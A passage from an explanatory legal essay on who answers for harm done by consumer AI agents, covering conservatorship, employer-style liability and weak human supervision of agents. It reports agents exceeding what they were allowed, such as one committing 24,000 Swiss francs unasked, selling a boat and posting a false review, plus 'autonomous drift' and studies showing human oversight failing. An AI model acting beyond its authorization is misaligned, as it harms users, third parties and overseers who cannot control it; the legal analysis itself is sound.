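A guardian does have to pay for her own failures. Suppose the court appointed George's daughter at the end of the second month, and she never opened his bank statements. The agent then placed five more orders, for $7,000. George's estate, meaning the property she manages for him, could seek from her whatever it failed to recover from the supplement company. If she couldn't pay, the company that issued her bond would have to.

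A victim with a claim against George can collect from his estate. The victim sends the conservator a written statement of what George owes and why, or files it with the court and sends her a copy. If the conservator does not reject the claim within 60 days, it is allowed. If she rejects it, the victim can ask the court to decide.

Appointing a conservator gives victims someone to deal with, but it adds no money to George's estate. If the estate is likely to run out, administrative costs are paid first, followed by certain government claims and the cost of care the conservator has arranged. Claims from before the appointment come next, and most later claims come last. A person injured by George's AI agent may therefore be paid only after the lawyers and the nursing home.

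### Can a guardian use an AI agent to do the job?

George's daughter has a job and might want an AI agent to pay his bills. The Uniform Act lets a conservator delegate work to a legal agent if a prudent conservator would do so. She must choose the agent carefully, define the task, monitor the work and correct any serious mistakes. Under the Maine Legislature's *Use of agent by guardian or conservator*, she cannot delegate all of her powers. The Massachusetts General Court's *Section 5-423A* is narrower and lets her delegate only investment management.

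These rules assume that the agent is a person or a company. The Uniform Act requires the agent to use reasonable care and makes it answerable in the state's courts. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) points out that software does not agree to work under anyone's control. A court would therefore be more likely to treat the AI agent as the conservator's tool than as her delegate, unless the provider had itself agreed to do the work.

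That would help her in Massachusetts, because a ban on delegating bill payments does not stop her from using software to make them. But under the Uniform Act, a conservator who chooses and monitors a legal agent properly is not liable for the agent's mistakes, and this protection might not cover a tool. She would still generally have to pay only if she was at fault, so the result would often be the same. George has more to lose from the difference, because his estate can sue a careless human bookkeeper, but with software it can sue only the provider.

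Suppose the AI agent pays a fake $900 roofing invoice. If George's daughter had required her approval for new payees and a fraudster got around that control, George's estate would probably bear the loss unless it could recover the money from the fraudster or the provider. If she had let the agent pay anyone and not checked the account for six months, she should have to repay him herself. A sensible conservator might give the agent a separate account with only a month's expenses, to limit the loss if she misses something.

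She also has to check whose name the agent uses. Under the Uniform Act, a conservator is personally liable on a contract if she doesn't disclose that she is acting as a conservator. If the AI agent fills in a checkout form with her name and address, she could be personally liable for George's new mattress.

An attorney-in-fact, someone who acts under a power of attorney, is in a similar position. Under the *Iowa Uniform Power of Attorney Act*, only a person can hold a power of attorney, and the same rule covers anyone to whom that person delegates authority. If George had given his daughter a power of attorney, she could use software to carry out her decisions, but she could not appoint the software to make them in her place.

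Software might still help her work out what George would have wanted. *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2024) proposes a tool that would predict an incapacitated patient's choices from information about that patient, such as earlier treatment decisions. Relatives often guess these choices wrong, and many find the responsibility distressing. *Should Artificial Intelligence-Based Patient Preference Predictors Be Used for Incapacitated Patients?* (Refolo, Sacchini and colleagues, 2025) reviews 16 publications on such tools. It describes a survey of 1,169 people in which 78.9 percent wanted a predictor used if a car accident left them unable to decide. Critics object that a correct prediction is not the same as a person's own choice, and that the tools could repeat biases in medical data. When the review appeared,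 nobody had built a working version for clinical use.

A shopping predictor trained on George's last seven months of purchases would wrongly predict that he wants supplements. His daughter would do better to use records from before his illness, and to treat the prediction as evidence rather than as a decision.

### Should the provider have a guardian's duties?

A guardian, like a lawyer or trustee, is a fiduciary and must put another person's interests ahead of her own. In *Who Does Your AI Work For?*, Erickson (2026) argues that conversational AI agents should meet a similar standard, because people give them sensitive information and rely on them for financial and medical matters. *Designing Fiduciary Artificial Intelligence* (2023) applies the idea to systems whose operators already owe fiduciary duties, and interprets loyalty as acting on the assessed best interests of the people the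 system serves.

Loyalty is probably the easiest of a guardian's duties to impose on a provider. If the supplement company paid the provider for each sale, the provider would have a conflict of interest. A court can undo a conservator's transaction if a substantial conflict affected it, unless the court approved the transaction beforehand. A similar rule for providers would not require anyone to diagnose George and would also protect Dana. The proposed AI AGENT Act includes a duty of loyalty.

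A conservator also must keep records and show them to people entitled to see them. Providers already have much of this information, but a log of 4,000 clicks would not help George's daughter. She needs a monthly statement of what the agent bought, from whom, and on whose instructions.

Spending limits could work like the rule that a conservator needs permission to sell a home. While he was well, George could have set a limit of $300 a month for new sellers and required a second person's approval to raise it. He could also have named his daughter as an outside reviewer, with access to the monthly statement and the power to pause the agent. This would have given her some of the oversight a court has over a conservator. People without a trusted relative would need an independent organization as the reviewer, and somebody would have to pay for it.

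George can agree to all of these protections while he is well. Letting a provider overrule him later is much harder to justify. A conservator can overrule him because a judge has heard evidence and found that he needs a conservator. A provider would rely on his messages and purchases to decide whether he needs overruling, and it would have a financial interest in that decision.

Software might help identify users who need an assessment. In *Evaluating Large Language Models for AI-Assisted Decision Support in Legal Capacity Assessment*, language models read standardized case descriptions and largely agreed with medical boards' recommendations. They did worse in borderline cases, especially where a less restrictive arrangement might have been enough. The models also had clinical information that a provider would normally lack. A provider could reasonably use such a system to suggest that George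 talk to his daughter or doctor, but not to decide that he has lost the right to shop.

The power to remove a guardian does not transfer well to AI agents either. A court that removes a conservator can appoint another person to take over the same duties. Disconnecting George's AI agent stops the supplement orders, but it also leaves nobody to pay his rent.

Guardianship law gives a reason not to make the provider George's guardian. A provider that charges George a monthly subscription sells him a service. Under the Uniform Act, someone who sells services to a person generally cannot become his conservator unless the two are related or clear and convincing evidence shows that the seller is the best candidate available.

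The model also does little to protect outsiders. A guardian owes her duties to the person in her care, and is not liable for that person's wrongs just because she is the guardian. If a legislature copied this rule for providers, George's provider would owe him loyalty, but his brother might find it harder to sue that provider over the boat.

### The disability-rights objection

Many disability-rights advocates think guardianship is the wrong model to copy. Article 12 of the UN Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities recognizes that disabled people have legal capacity on an equal basis with others, and requires states to help them exercise it. The Committee on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities' *General comment No. 1* (2014) interprets this to mean that an impairment must never be a ground for denying someone legal capacity, and that states must replace substitute decision-making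 with supported decision-making. Under supported decision-making, George's daughter might explain an order to him and help him cancel it, but the decision would remain his.

The Committee defines substitute decision-making broadly enough to include even a limited conservatorship, because removing a person's capacity for a single decision counts. The International Disability Alliance records that the Committee criticized Germany in 2023 because a reform of guardianship law had not eliminated all substitute decision-making. In 2025 the Committee raised a similar concern about the large number of people under guardianship in Finland (International Disability Alliance, 2025). The United States has signed the Convention but not ratified it, so the treaty does not bind American courts.

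If providers of AI agents have to refund every bad purchase by a person with dementia, their cheapest response may be to close the accounts of people who seem confused. Many of these people could still use an agent safely, and some need one to keep living at home. Quinn (2022) noted in *Rights of persons with disabilities*, a report to the UN Human Rights Council, that AI can benefit disabled people enormously.

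Milder restrictions can do harm too. Meng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Balancing Safety and Autonomy*, studied 45 people with cognitive impairment who used AI tools, mostly for managing their health. They interviewed 31 of them and relied on doctors or relatives for the other 14. One man with mild impairment could not change a reminder's time until a second person scanned their face. Another, whose software kept telling him to consult his family, objected: "I am an adult, and I should have my own dignity." But a man with moderate impairment found that limited information now suited him, although he thought it would once have made him angry.

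People with severe impairment rarely seemed to object to the restrictions. Meng and colleagues warn that this doesn't prove the restrictions worked well, since some of these people may no longer have been able to complain, and their caregivers did much of the talking. The study did not test whether the safeguards prevented financial losses, and a reminder app is less dangerous than software with access to a bank account. Still, the study suggests that requiring family approval for every user with a diagnosis would be a mistake.

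People can avoid some of the damage by choosing their safeguards early. *“Let’s Talk Tech” in the Algorithmic Age* (Berridge and Turner, 2024) studied a tool that helps people with dementia and their care partners decide together which technologies to use. Twenty-nine people with dementia took part. George and his daughter could have had a similar conversation about spending limits soon after his diagnosis.

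The Committee's position is harder to accept once support has failed. If George's daughter explains the orders every month and he approves the next one an hour later, more explanation is unlikely to protect his savings. The Committee says others should then follow the best interpretation of his will and preferences, rather than what they think is good for him. A conservator in Maine has to start with a similar test. The two approaches differ if following that interpretation would leave George unable to pay for his care. The Uniform Act then lets the conservator refuse, which seems the better rule, provided that a court has looked at his case first.

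### What George's conservator could recover

Suppose a court appoints George's daughter as his conservator in the eighth month. She should first tell the bank to refuse further payments to the supplement company, then disconnect the AI agent. She may need a separate court order to open his account with the provider, because the law on digital assets limits a conservator's access. If the court has taken away George's right to make such purchases and the agent still places an eighth order, that contract is void against him, even if the company did not know about the conservatorship.

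The appointment lets George's daughter cancel the first seven orders on his behalf, and sue the company or settle with it, but it does not cancel them automatically. She would have to prove that George lacked capacity when each order went through, and a judge's finding in month eight is only indirect evidence about month one. Records from his memory clinic would help. If she succeeds, she can recover what George could have recovered himself, which is up to $9,800 in most American states and probably less in England.

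She has weaker claims against everyone else. The bank followed instructions that George gave while he was well. Guardianship law gives her no claim against the provider, so she would have to rely on negligence, product liability or consumer law. She cannot recover from the family because none of them was his guardian when the money was spent.

The legal costs, evaluation and bond may come out of George's money and could use up much of a $9,800 refund. If the orders are his only problem, his daughter could ask for a protective arrangement instead. Under the Hawaii Legislature's text, a judge can invalidate particular transactions without appointing a conservator. The judge can also bar a specified person from access to George's property if that access puts George at serious risk of financial harm. "Person" includes companies, so the order could cut off the provider's access to his bank account.

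The boat will add nothing to George's estate. If his brother takes it back, his daughter has to deal with the buyer's claim for a refund. That claim ranks behind the cost of George's care if his savings are running out.

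## Should anyone answer for an AI agent as an employer does for an employee?

A guardian seldom has to pay when the person in her care injures somebody, but an employer often does when an employee injures somebody. Lawyers call this form of vicarious liability respondeat superior, Latin for "let the master answer." A similar rule for AI agents would help the small seller whose website Maya's agent overloaded and the builder whom Dana's agent defamed, because neither can easily prove that a particular person was careless. To apply the rule to an AI agent, a court has to decide who the agent's master is.

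### How the rule works for people

Under § 2.04 of the American Law Institute's Restatement (Third) of Agency, an employer is liable if the victim proves that an employee committed a tort while acting within the scope of employment. Section 7.07 defines an employee as a legal agent whose principal controls, or has the right to control, how he does the work. He does not have to be paid, so a nephew who minds the family shop for free can count.

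People who hire an independent contractor usually escape this liability. Open Casebook's *Vicarious Liability* contrasts a store clerk, who follows the owner's instructions, with an electrician who comes to fix the lights, sets his own hours and uses his own tools. The store pays if the clerk drops a box on a customer, but if the electrician drops a lamp on her, she generally has to sue him or the firm that employs him.

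As in agency law generally, a right of control is enough even if nobody uses it. In *Weber v. Stokely-Van Camp, Inc.* (1966), the Minnesota Supreme Court acknowledged that this could be illogical, since an employer may have "little or no opportunity" to direct the employee.

An employer can also be liable for its own carelessness. Section 7.05 covers negligence in selecting, training or supervising a legal agent, such as hiring a courier with three convictions for drunk driving. Respondeat superior applies even when the employer made no such mistake, and it can cover acts the employer expressly forbade, according to a textbook published by Lumen Learning.

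Courts give several reasons for making a blameless employer pay for harm its workers cause. The employer can choose, train and discipline its workers, so liability gives it a reason to prevent accidents. It also profits from their work. It can buy insurance or raise its prices slightly, whereas the victim would bear the whole loss at once. The ability to pay can't justify the rule on its own, because it would also let victims sue any rich bystander. Dalley's theory that people who act through others should bear the consequences also supports the rule.

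### Whose carelessness, if the agent is software?

Under respondeat superior, an employer is liable only if the employee is. If a delivery driver was driving perfectly when a child ran into the road, his company owes nothing under this rule. An AI agent owes nobody a duty of care, so strictly speaking it cannot be negligent, and whoever was treated as its employer would not be liable under the rule either.

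In *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, Ayres and Balkin (2024) propose that courts judge an AI agent's conduct by objective standards, as negligence law already judges people, and hold the people and companies behind the agent to those standards. For torts that require intent, courts would presume that the program intended the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of its actions. Some laws make a speaker's liability depend on what the speaker actually knew, because people might otherwise be afraid to speak. Ayres and Balkin see no reason to apply this more lenient test to software, which has no such fear.

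The proposed presumption of intent would remove one obstacle for the small seller, whose claim for trespass to chattels looked weak because Maya did not mean to interfere with the website. If her agent kept reloading the website after repeated error messages, a court could presume that the agent intended the overload.

Gervais and Nay (2026) take a similar approach to intent in *The Phantom Agent*. They propose factors for deciding when the law should treat an AI system's conduct as intentional, and they would attribute that conduct to humans without making software a legal person.

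Dana's false review shows that Ayres and Balkin's proposal can mean two things. They argue that nobody should get a lower duty of care by replacing a human agent with an AI agent. On that principle, a court would ask what a careful human assistant would have done before writing, for example, that the builder had abandoned a job. The assistant would have looked through Dana's emails or asked Dana. The AI agent did neither, so whoever stands in the employer's place owes the builder $15,000, even if no engineer made a mistake.

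But Ayres and Balkin are more cautious about defamation. They reject the comparison with a careless journalist, because a language model predicts text and does not research a topic as a journalist does. They instead compare the model with a badly designed product, which would make its designers liable if they were negligent in designing or training it. The builder would then have to show negligence in a development process he has never seen.

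The cautious version suited the chatbots of 2024. A current AI agent can open the builder's website, read Dana's messages and compare the dates before it posts anything, so it is now reasonable to ask whether it took the steps a careful assistant would have taken. The builder can also argue that question much more easily, because he knows what happened on the job. But he still can't tell from the objective standard whom to sue.

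### Is the employer the user or the provider?

In *AI Entities as AI Agents*, Lior (2020) argues in detail for applying respondeat superior to AI. An AI system cannot pay damages, so Lior compares it to a judgment-proof human agent, whose victims must seek compensation from the principal. To identify the principal, Lior would ask who was best able to monitor, supervise and guide the system, because that person can do the most to prevent accidents. A court could instead ask who sent the system on its task.

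In one of Lior's examples, a security robot patrolling a shopping mall's parking lot runs over a small child. If the mall chose the robot's route and could monitor it remotely, the mall is the principal. If the robot's designer also knew about the malfunction and failed to update the software, Lior would divide the liability between the mall and the designer.

Lior expects control to pass from designers to operators and owners as AI becomes more common. That is plausible for a robot that a mall buys and keeps. But the provider of a consumer AI agent keeps running it after the sale, and can change how all its agents behave with one update.

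Dana has some control over her AI agent, since she tells it what to do and can disconnect it. She would also have enjoyed the trip. But she does not decide how it searches the web or what it checks before posting a review, and without insurance she would have to pay the $15,000 herself. The case for treating the user as the employer is even weaker for Maya, who cannot supervise anybody, and for George, who has lost the ability to do so.

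The usual reasons for employer liability fit the provider better. The provider decides which actions need approval, collects the subscription fees, and can correct a fault for every user at once. It can also spread the builder's $15,000 over so many subscribers that none would notice.

Suppose Dana had subscribed to a concierge firm instead, and one of its clerks had carelessly posted the false review. The firm would have to compensate the builder because the clerk works for it. It would be strange for the builder to lose that claim if the firm replaced its clerks with an AI agent. Similarly, a taxi company answers for how its drivers drive, even though passengers choose the destination.

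A provider might reply that it only lends the agent to Dana, who then gives the orders. An English court considered a lent employee in *Mersey Docks and Harbour Board v Coggins & Griffith* (1947). A harbor authority had hired out a crane and its driver to a company, and the driver negligently injured a man. Under the contract, the driver was the company's servant. The House of Lords still held the harbor authority liable, because the company could tell the driver what to lift but not how to work the crane. A provider's terms may likewise make the user responsible for everything, but the builder never agreed to them.

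The provider may have licensed the model from a separate developer. In *AI Agents' Shadow Principals*, Lee (2025) would adapt agency law to deal with such developers rather than abandon it. Lior would make all the principals jointly and severally liable, so that the victim could collect the full amount from any of them. The builder could then sue the provider, and the provider would have to recover the developer's share.

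Lior would identify the principal separately after each accident. This weakens the argument, because a user who doesn't know she is the employer until a judge tells her has no reason to buy insurance beforehand. A fixed rule that the provider is the employer would sometimes make the wrong party liable, but companies and insurers could plan for it.

### Can a child be an employer?

Even if courts chose the user, an old line of American cases could protect Maya. In *Covault v. Nevitt* (1914), the Wisconsin Supreme Court held that a child who owned a property was not liable for its janitor's negligence. It reasoned that an employer's liability rests on a contract of employment, which a child had no power to make. A Missouri court followed the same rule in *Hodge v. Feiner Ex Rel. Feiner* (1936), a case about a minor's alleged driver.

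The rule could be very hard on victims. In the Michigan Supreme Court's *Payette v. Fleischman* (1950), a minor owned a carpet and linoleum company, which an adult ran for him with a probate court's approval. An employee laying linoleum broke a gas valve, and the explosion damaged the customers' home. The customers had sued the adults too late, and the court refused to make the minor pay, even though he owned the business.

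The New Jersey Supreme Court disagreed in *Scott v. Schisler* (1931). An 18-year-old student had borrowed his father's car and asked a friend to drive it back from a football game. The friend crashed, and a jury awarded one of the injured people $10,000. The court upheld the verdict against the student because his appointment of the friend was voidable rather than void, so he was answerable for the friend's negligence as long as he let the arrangement continue.

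O'Hare's *Agency, Infancy and Incapacity* shows that the reasoning in *Covault* has lost much of its support. American courts increasingly treated a child's appointment of an agent as voidable. In England, Lord Denning declared in 1953 that such an appointment was always void, but corrected himself in 1970. The modern Restatement also lets a child appoint a legal agent, subject to the child's usual right to cancel. But *Covault* and *Payette* may still bind lower courts in Wisconsin and Michigan, and under a California statute (FindLaw, *California Code, Family Code*), a minor still cannot "give a delegation of power."

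Under the old rule, children were still liable for their own carelessness. In *Palmer v. Miller* (1942), a friend was driving 20-year-old George Miller, then still a minor, to a doctor in Miller's mother's car when the car hit a tree. The Illinois Supreme Court held that Miller was not liable as the driver's employer, but that someone in charge of a car can be negligent if he sits in it and fails to control the driver. By the same logic, Maya could be liable if she watched her agent overload the website and did nothing.

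A twelve-year-old user who was not watching her AI agent probably owes the small seller nothing. If a court treats the agent as her employee, *Covault* protects her, and if it treats the agent as her tool, she is liable only for her own carelessness. Treating the user as the employer would therefore leave the seller without compensation in many states, and even in New Jersey the seller would have to collect from a child.

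George was an adult when he set up his agent, so these cases do not help him. Lior suggests that when a principal loses mental capacity, the AI system acquires a new principal. That would presumably be the provider. But George's dementia came on gradually, so nobody could say on which day the provider took over.

### When an agent departs from its task

Employers do not answer for everything their employees do. A delivery driver who leaves his route to buy a coffee is on a detour, and his employer still pays if he hits somebody. If he takes the van to visit his girlfriend in another town, he is on a frolic, and the employer usually does not pay. Under § 7.07, an act falls outside the scope of employment if it is part of an independent course of conduct that the employee does not intend to serve any purpose of the employer. In *Aaron Engler v. Gulf Interstate Engineering Inc* (2012), Arizona's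 Supreme Court also considered whether the employer had a right to control what the employee was doing. It held that the employer was not liable for a crash its employee caused after going out to dinner on a work trip.

This test depends on employees having purposes of their own. In a case that reached the Maine Supreme Judicial Court in 2024, the trial judge had rejected a claim because the employee's conduct was "not actuated by a purpose to serve" the employer. Lior argues that an AI system has no private interests, and that the danger is excessive loyalty, which can lead it to take bizarre or extreme measures to finish a task. Maya's agent fits this description well. On Lior's account, almost everything an AI agent does would fall within the scope of its work. That may be too simple. Gervais and Nay cite experiments in which AI agents persisted in goals and developed strategies of their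 own.

Yao (2026), in *Acting with AI*, makes more room for frolics by sorting cases according to how the user and the agent planned the harmful step:

- **Pure tool use:** The user controls each step, as with a calculator, and the ordinary law on defective products applies.
- **Collaborative planning:** Usually the user sets a goal and the agent chooses the means, which Yao compares to hiring an independent contractor. Sometimes the agent advises and the user acts, as when lawyers filed a brief citing court decisions that ChatGPT had invented. Liability then depends partly on whether the user had the information needed to check the advice.
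- **Autonomous drift:** The agent pursues an aim that the user never gave it. Yao treats this as a frolic, so the user is not liable and the developer faces strict product liability.

To decide which category applies, a court would examine the interaction log, a timestamped record of the user's instructions, the agent's actions and any approvals. It would ask whether the user set a goal and whether a chain of ordinary steps connects that goal to the harm. It would also ask whether the agent stayed within its permissions, and whether it did something risky, such as publishing an accusation, without asking first. The answers can differ from step to step in the same incident.

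A user who gives one vague instruction and leaves usually falls under collaborative planning. Yao's example is Sebastian Heyneman, who asked an AI agent to get him a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent agreed to a corporate sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs, about $31,000. Heyneman had not authorized this, but it served the goal he had set, so Yao does not count it as drift. Under the test for independent contractors, Heyneman would not automatically be responsible. The companies behind the agent might be liable for letting it make such commitments without a spending cap or a request for confirmation.

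Maya's case is similar, because she wanted tickets and reloading the website was a means of getting them. George's case depends on what he asked the agent to do. If he told it to raise some cash, selling his boat was a means to that end, but if he only asked it to pay his bills on time, the sale looks more like drift.

Yao's approach gives users an incentive to control their agents less. A user who tells her agent to get tickets and walks away exercises less control, and so looks less like an employer, than one who specifies which websites it may visit and how often, even though the second user behaved more responsibly. Yao partly corrects this by allowing a court to assign some of the blame to a user who knowingly gave the agent blanket authority. The rule in § 7.05 on careless supervision could do the same.

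The comparison with independent contractors also leaves a gap, because a customer injured by an electrician can sue the electrician, but nobody can sue Dana's AI agent. Some company has to be open to suit instead, and the provider is the obvious candidate. The provider should then remain responsible when the agent drifts from its task. The law excuses an employer from paying for a driver's frolic partly because the driver's personal life is his own business, but an AI agent has no personal life, and the provider released it. Even if a hacker takes over the agent, Lior would hold the designer, programmer or manufacturer responsible rather than the owner, who can do little to prevent the attack.

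Yao recognizes that the company most likely to be liable also controls the log, and would let courts hold missing or altered records against it. This will help the small seller only if it can identify the right company. The seller sees only a flood of requests, which may not show whose agent sent them.

### Agents that delegate to other agents

Suppose Maya's AI agent passes the search to another company's ticket-finding agent, which starts 50 more agents to watch the seller's website. Gabison and Xian (2025) examine such chains in *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems*. They think a user who carelessly chooses the first agent could be liable for negligent selection, but that a claim for negligent supervision is more likely once that agent starts choosing others. The amount of supervision should depend on the task, so an agent that designs a public library and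 orders the materials needs more supervision than one that books a vacation.

Maya can hardly supervise one agent, let alone 52. When a human agent delegates work to a subagent, the agent is responsible to the principal for what the subagent does. Software in the middle of a chain of agents can't take on that responsibility, so a company has to.

Gabison and Xian warn that holding only the coordinating agent responsible gives nobody a reason to improve the other agents. They also describe cascading failures, in which one agent's error causes errors in the next, so the victim cannot tell which agent caused the harm. If courts cannot separate the causes, they may make each company liable for the whole loss. When a system is too opaque to explain, courts may also infer carelessness from the harm itself.

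The seller's case could depend on that inference. If each of the 50 agents loads the page once a second, perhaps none of them is careless on its own, but together they may block real customers. Respondeat superior works badly here because it starts with a wrong by a particular employee. The seller would do better to argue that the ticket-finding company was itself negligent in starting 50 agents without limiting their combined traffic.

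### Does the comparison with employment fit?

Employers influence their workers with pay, supervision and the threat of dismissal. Kolt (2026) doubts that incentives, monitoring and enforcement will work as well on AI agents, which make decisions people cannot interpret and act at unprecedented speed and scale. This is a good reason not to rely on an AI agent's fear of punishment. But respondeat superior puts financial pressure on the employer, and a provider in the employer's position can retrain its agents, restrict them or withdraw them from sale. Lior adds that a company has more reason to reconsider how widely it uses a risky technology if it must pay even when it was careful than if it pays only when it was careless.

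The provider would pay without being at fault, but the victim would still have to show that the agent fell below the standard of a careful person, so Lior's term for the result, "strict liability," is only partly accurate. That standard is harder to apply when the agent does something no person could do, such as reading 3,000 web pages in a minute. A court could ask what a careful person with the agent's abilities would have done, though juries would have little experience to guide them.

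Gabison and Xian note that software resembles both a product and a service, and that an AI agent becomes more like a service as it becomes more autonomous. The distinction matters because a victim who relies on product liability generally has to prove a defect. Even a good human assistant occasionally makes a careless mistake, and her employer pays for it without anyone having to show that her training was flawed. Vicarious liability would give the victims of a generally reliable AI agent the same protection.

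### What the provider would owe in the three cases

The Restatement's definition of an employee covers only persons, so an American court would have to extend existing law to make a provider pay in this way. If a court did, the provider would be the better choice of employer in all three cases.

In Maya's case, the provider should pay the $8,000 if the agent kept reloading the seller's website after repeated error messages. If the website gave no sign of trouble, a human assistant would probably not have been liable for looking at it, and the provider should not be liable either.

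George's boat is different, because an honest mistake about ownership is no defense to conversion. If a human auctioneer had sold it for him, the auctioneer's employer could be liable. George's provider would therefore owe his brother the boat's value if his brother could not get it back. If his brother does get it back, the buyer loses $6,000. The buyer would have a good claim against the provider if the agent told him the boat was George's after reading emails showing that it was not.

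The provider should also answer to the builder for the false review, because a careful assistant would have checked the facts. But Dana approved the post, and a client who approves a false press release can be liable alongside the public-relations firm that wrote it, because she took part in publishing it. The builder could try to recover his $15,000 from either Dana or the provider, and Dana's liability would depend on how carefully she should have read the post before approving it.

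## How much must an inattentive user answer for?

Dana approved the false review of the builder without reading it. Few people would sympathize with a client who approved a press release that way, but that client had only one document to read, and an AI agent may ask for permission dozens of times a day. How carefully the law should require Dana to read these requests depends partly on whether people can keep reading so many with care.

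### Can people supervise an AI agent?

Much of the evidence comes from coding agents, whose users tend to know more about software than Dana does. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analyzed millions of interactions, many of them with Claude Code, its coding agent. New users let it run without any manual approval in about 20 percent of sessions, compared with over 40 percent among people who had used it 750 times. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 percent of turns compared with 5 percent for beginners. They seem to have stopped checking each step and started watching for trouble, which is sensible if the trouble is visible. Some may have switched to automatic approval because they disliked the default, since Claude Code originally asked for approval of every action.

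Anthropic later tested how carefully people read the prompts they do see. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that users approve 97 percent of permission prompts. That proves little by itself, since most prompts are probably for harmless commands. So a research vendor hired 1,053 paid testers for a coding study without telling them what it was measuring. Partway through each session, one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 percent, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 percent early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts.

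Anthropic used these results to justify making automated review the default, so it had an interest in showing that human review works badly. The testers also had less to lose than people working on their own projects. But even if they had done much better, they would still have approved most of the dangerous commands.

The same users reject 39 percent of the plans Claude Code presents for approval, so they apparently read these descriptions of what the agent intends to do. They are much worse at judging a long series of small technical steps.

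*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) studied errands more like Dana's. The 113 participants, none of whom worked in software, supervised a simulated agent through 18 email, travel and shopping actions. Seven of the actions, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or posting publicly that the user was traveling, went beyond what the user had asked for.

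One group had to allow or deny every action, and blocked 59.6 percent of the unrequested ones. A second group decided only on actions that an automated reviewer passed to them, which included all seven unrequested ones, and blocked 53.9 percent. A third group set rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information. They could have banned any of these, but set 114 of their 140 rules to "ask." When the agent asked, they approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions. This group blocked only about 40 percent overall.

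Not all of these approvals were mistakes. Nearly everyone approved a phone call to confirm a flight, and many presumably wanted it. But about a third of the people who reviewed every action let the agent permanently delete an old work timesheet. Participants in all three groups said they felt in control.

People also miss errors in work that looks good. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people six programming tasks each and an AI agent to help. In two of the six, the agent's code contained a defect that the basic checks did not reveal. Participants fixed 28 of the 71 hidden defects for which the researchers had results. When they missed a defect, they rated their confidence at four or five out of five 79 percent of the time. They spent almost 11 minutes on the tasks where they fixed the defect and less than six on those where they did not.

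A visible failure made participants more careful, but not for long. They caught half of the hidden defects in tasks that came right after an obvious failure, but only one of 11 when a correct task came in between. These numbers are small, but they suggest that a single bad hotel booking would not keep Dana alert for the rest of the month.

Better displays may not solve the problem. In three user studies, *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) found that an improved display helped people find an agent's errors faster and made them more confident, but no more accurate. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) examined websites designed to manipulate shoppers. Human supervision helped avoid the tricks, but supervisors focused on the agent's chosen path and became less aware of the manipulation around it.

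Dana cannot easily choose a better method, either. Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, reviewed five commercial agents and found that the agents relied heavily on user approval, which can tire people into granting too much. Often the only alternative was an automated reviewer that the user had little or no control over.

Dana is more careless than most of these participants, since she reads nothing. But a conscientious user would also miss many of the mistakes. A law that assumes users review every prompt carefully would therefore make them answer for failures that providers can predict.

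### The moral crumple zone

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argued that a person working with a complex automated system can become a "moral crumple zone," absorbing the blame when the system fails despite having little control over it. The term comes from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. A moral crumple zone protects the reputation of the technology and the company behind it.

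One of Elish's examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice had blocked the plane's speed sensors, and the autopilot disconnected. The pilots suddenly had to fly by hand at high altitude, with unreliable speed readings, and they made serious mistakes. Much of the public discussion focused on those mistakes. Elish pointed out that automation had also left pilots with less practice at this kind of flying.

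Elish's concept is a reason to examine how much control a person had before treating her approval as the whole explanation. Elish did not argue that the human is always innocent. The pilots did handle the plane badly, and Dana did approve the review. The concept is less useful for dividing a loss, because it gives no way to decide how much blame a person deserves if she had some control and used it badly.

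*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) describes how users gradually become inattentive. Experienced developers come to assume that an agent will follow its plan and that code is correct if it passes its tests. These shortcuts save time and usually work, so people have little reason to abandon them until something goes wrong.

### Terms that make supervision the user's job

Companies often use contracts to make users responsible for supervision that users do badly. The American retailer Target treats a purchase by an approved AI shopping agent as the customer's own and makes the customer responsible for reviewing what the agent does. According to SlashGear's *You Should Remember This Warning When Using An AI Shopping Agent*, Target does not guarantee "that an Agentic Commerce Agent will act exactly as you intend." Customers can still return or exchange what the agent buys.

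Target has a reasonable case, because it did not build or choose the agent and cannot see the customer's instructions. A customer who can return an unwanted lamp also loses very little. A similar demand from the agent's provider is harder to defend, because the provider designed the prompts that the user is supposed to review.

Greenwood's *Loyal Agent Evals* (2026) surveyed the consumer terms of Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok in April 2026. All four put the risk of relying on the AI's output largely on the user, through accuracy warnings, disclaimers and limits on liability. None accepted a duty of loyalty or care toward the user. More expensive plans generally offered more capacity but did not change these terms.

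Greenwood contrasts these terms with those of companies that sell software to law firms. Those companies often agree to act as a firm's confidential agent, because otherwise the firm's clients might lose legal protection for their communications with their lawyers. AI companies could therefore accept narrower duties, such as asking for confirmation before a large purchase, without accepting responsibility for everything, but they have little reason to while consumers don't demand it.

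None of these terms bind the builder, so the provider cannot use them to tell him that Dana was responsible for checking.

A German court rejected a related argument in June 2026, when it held Google liable for the AI summaries it shows above search results. According to *AI and Liability* (Schneier, 2026), Google argued, among other things, that "users can check for themselves" and that people know not to trust AI blindly, but the court treated the summaries as an expression of Google's own business.

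The defense is especially weak when an AI system harms someone other than the reader. Schneier mentions Ashley MacIsaac, a Canadian fiddler who sued in Ontario after a Google summary falsely identified him as a sex offender. MacIsaac cannot make every reader check the summary, and a concert promoter who reads it may hire someone else. Likewise, the builder cannot make every reader check Dana's review.

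But the ruling would not decide Dana's case, even in Germany. Google published its summaries itself, without any user's approval. Dana gave her approval before publication and could have stopped it by refusing. The ruling supports making the provider answer even though she failed to check, but it doesn't show that she should owe nothing.

### What a jury did with a distracted driver

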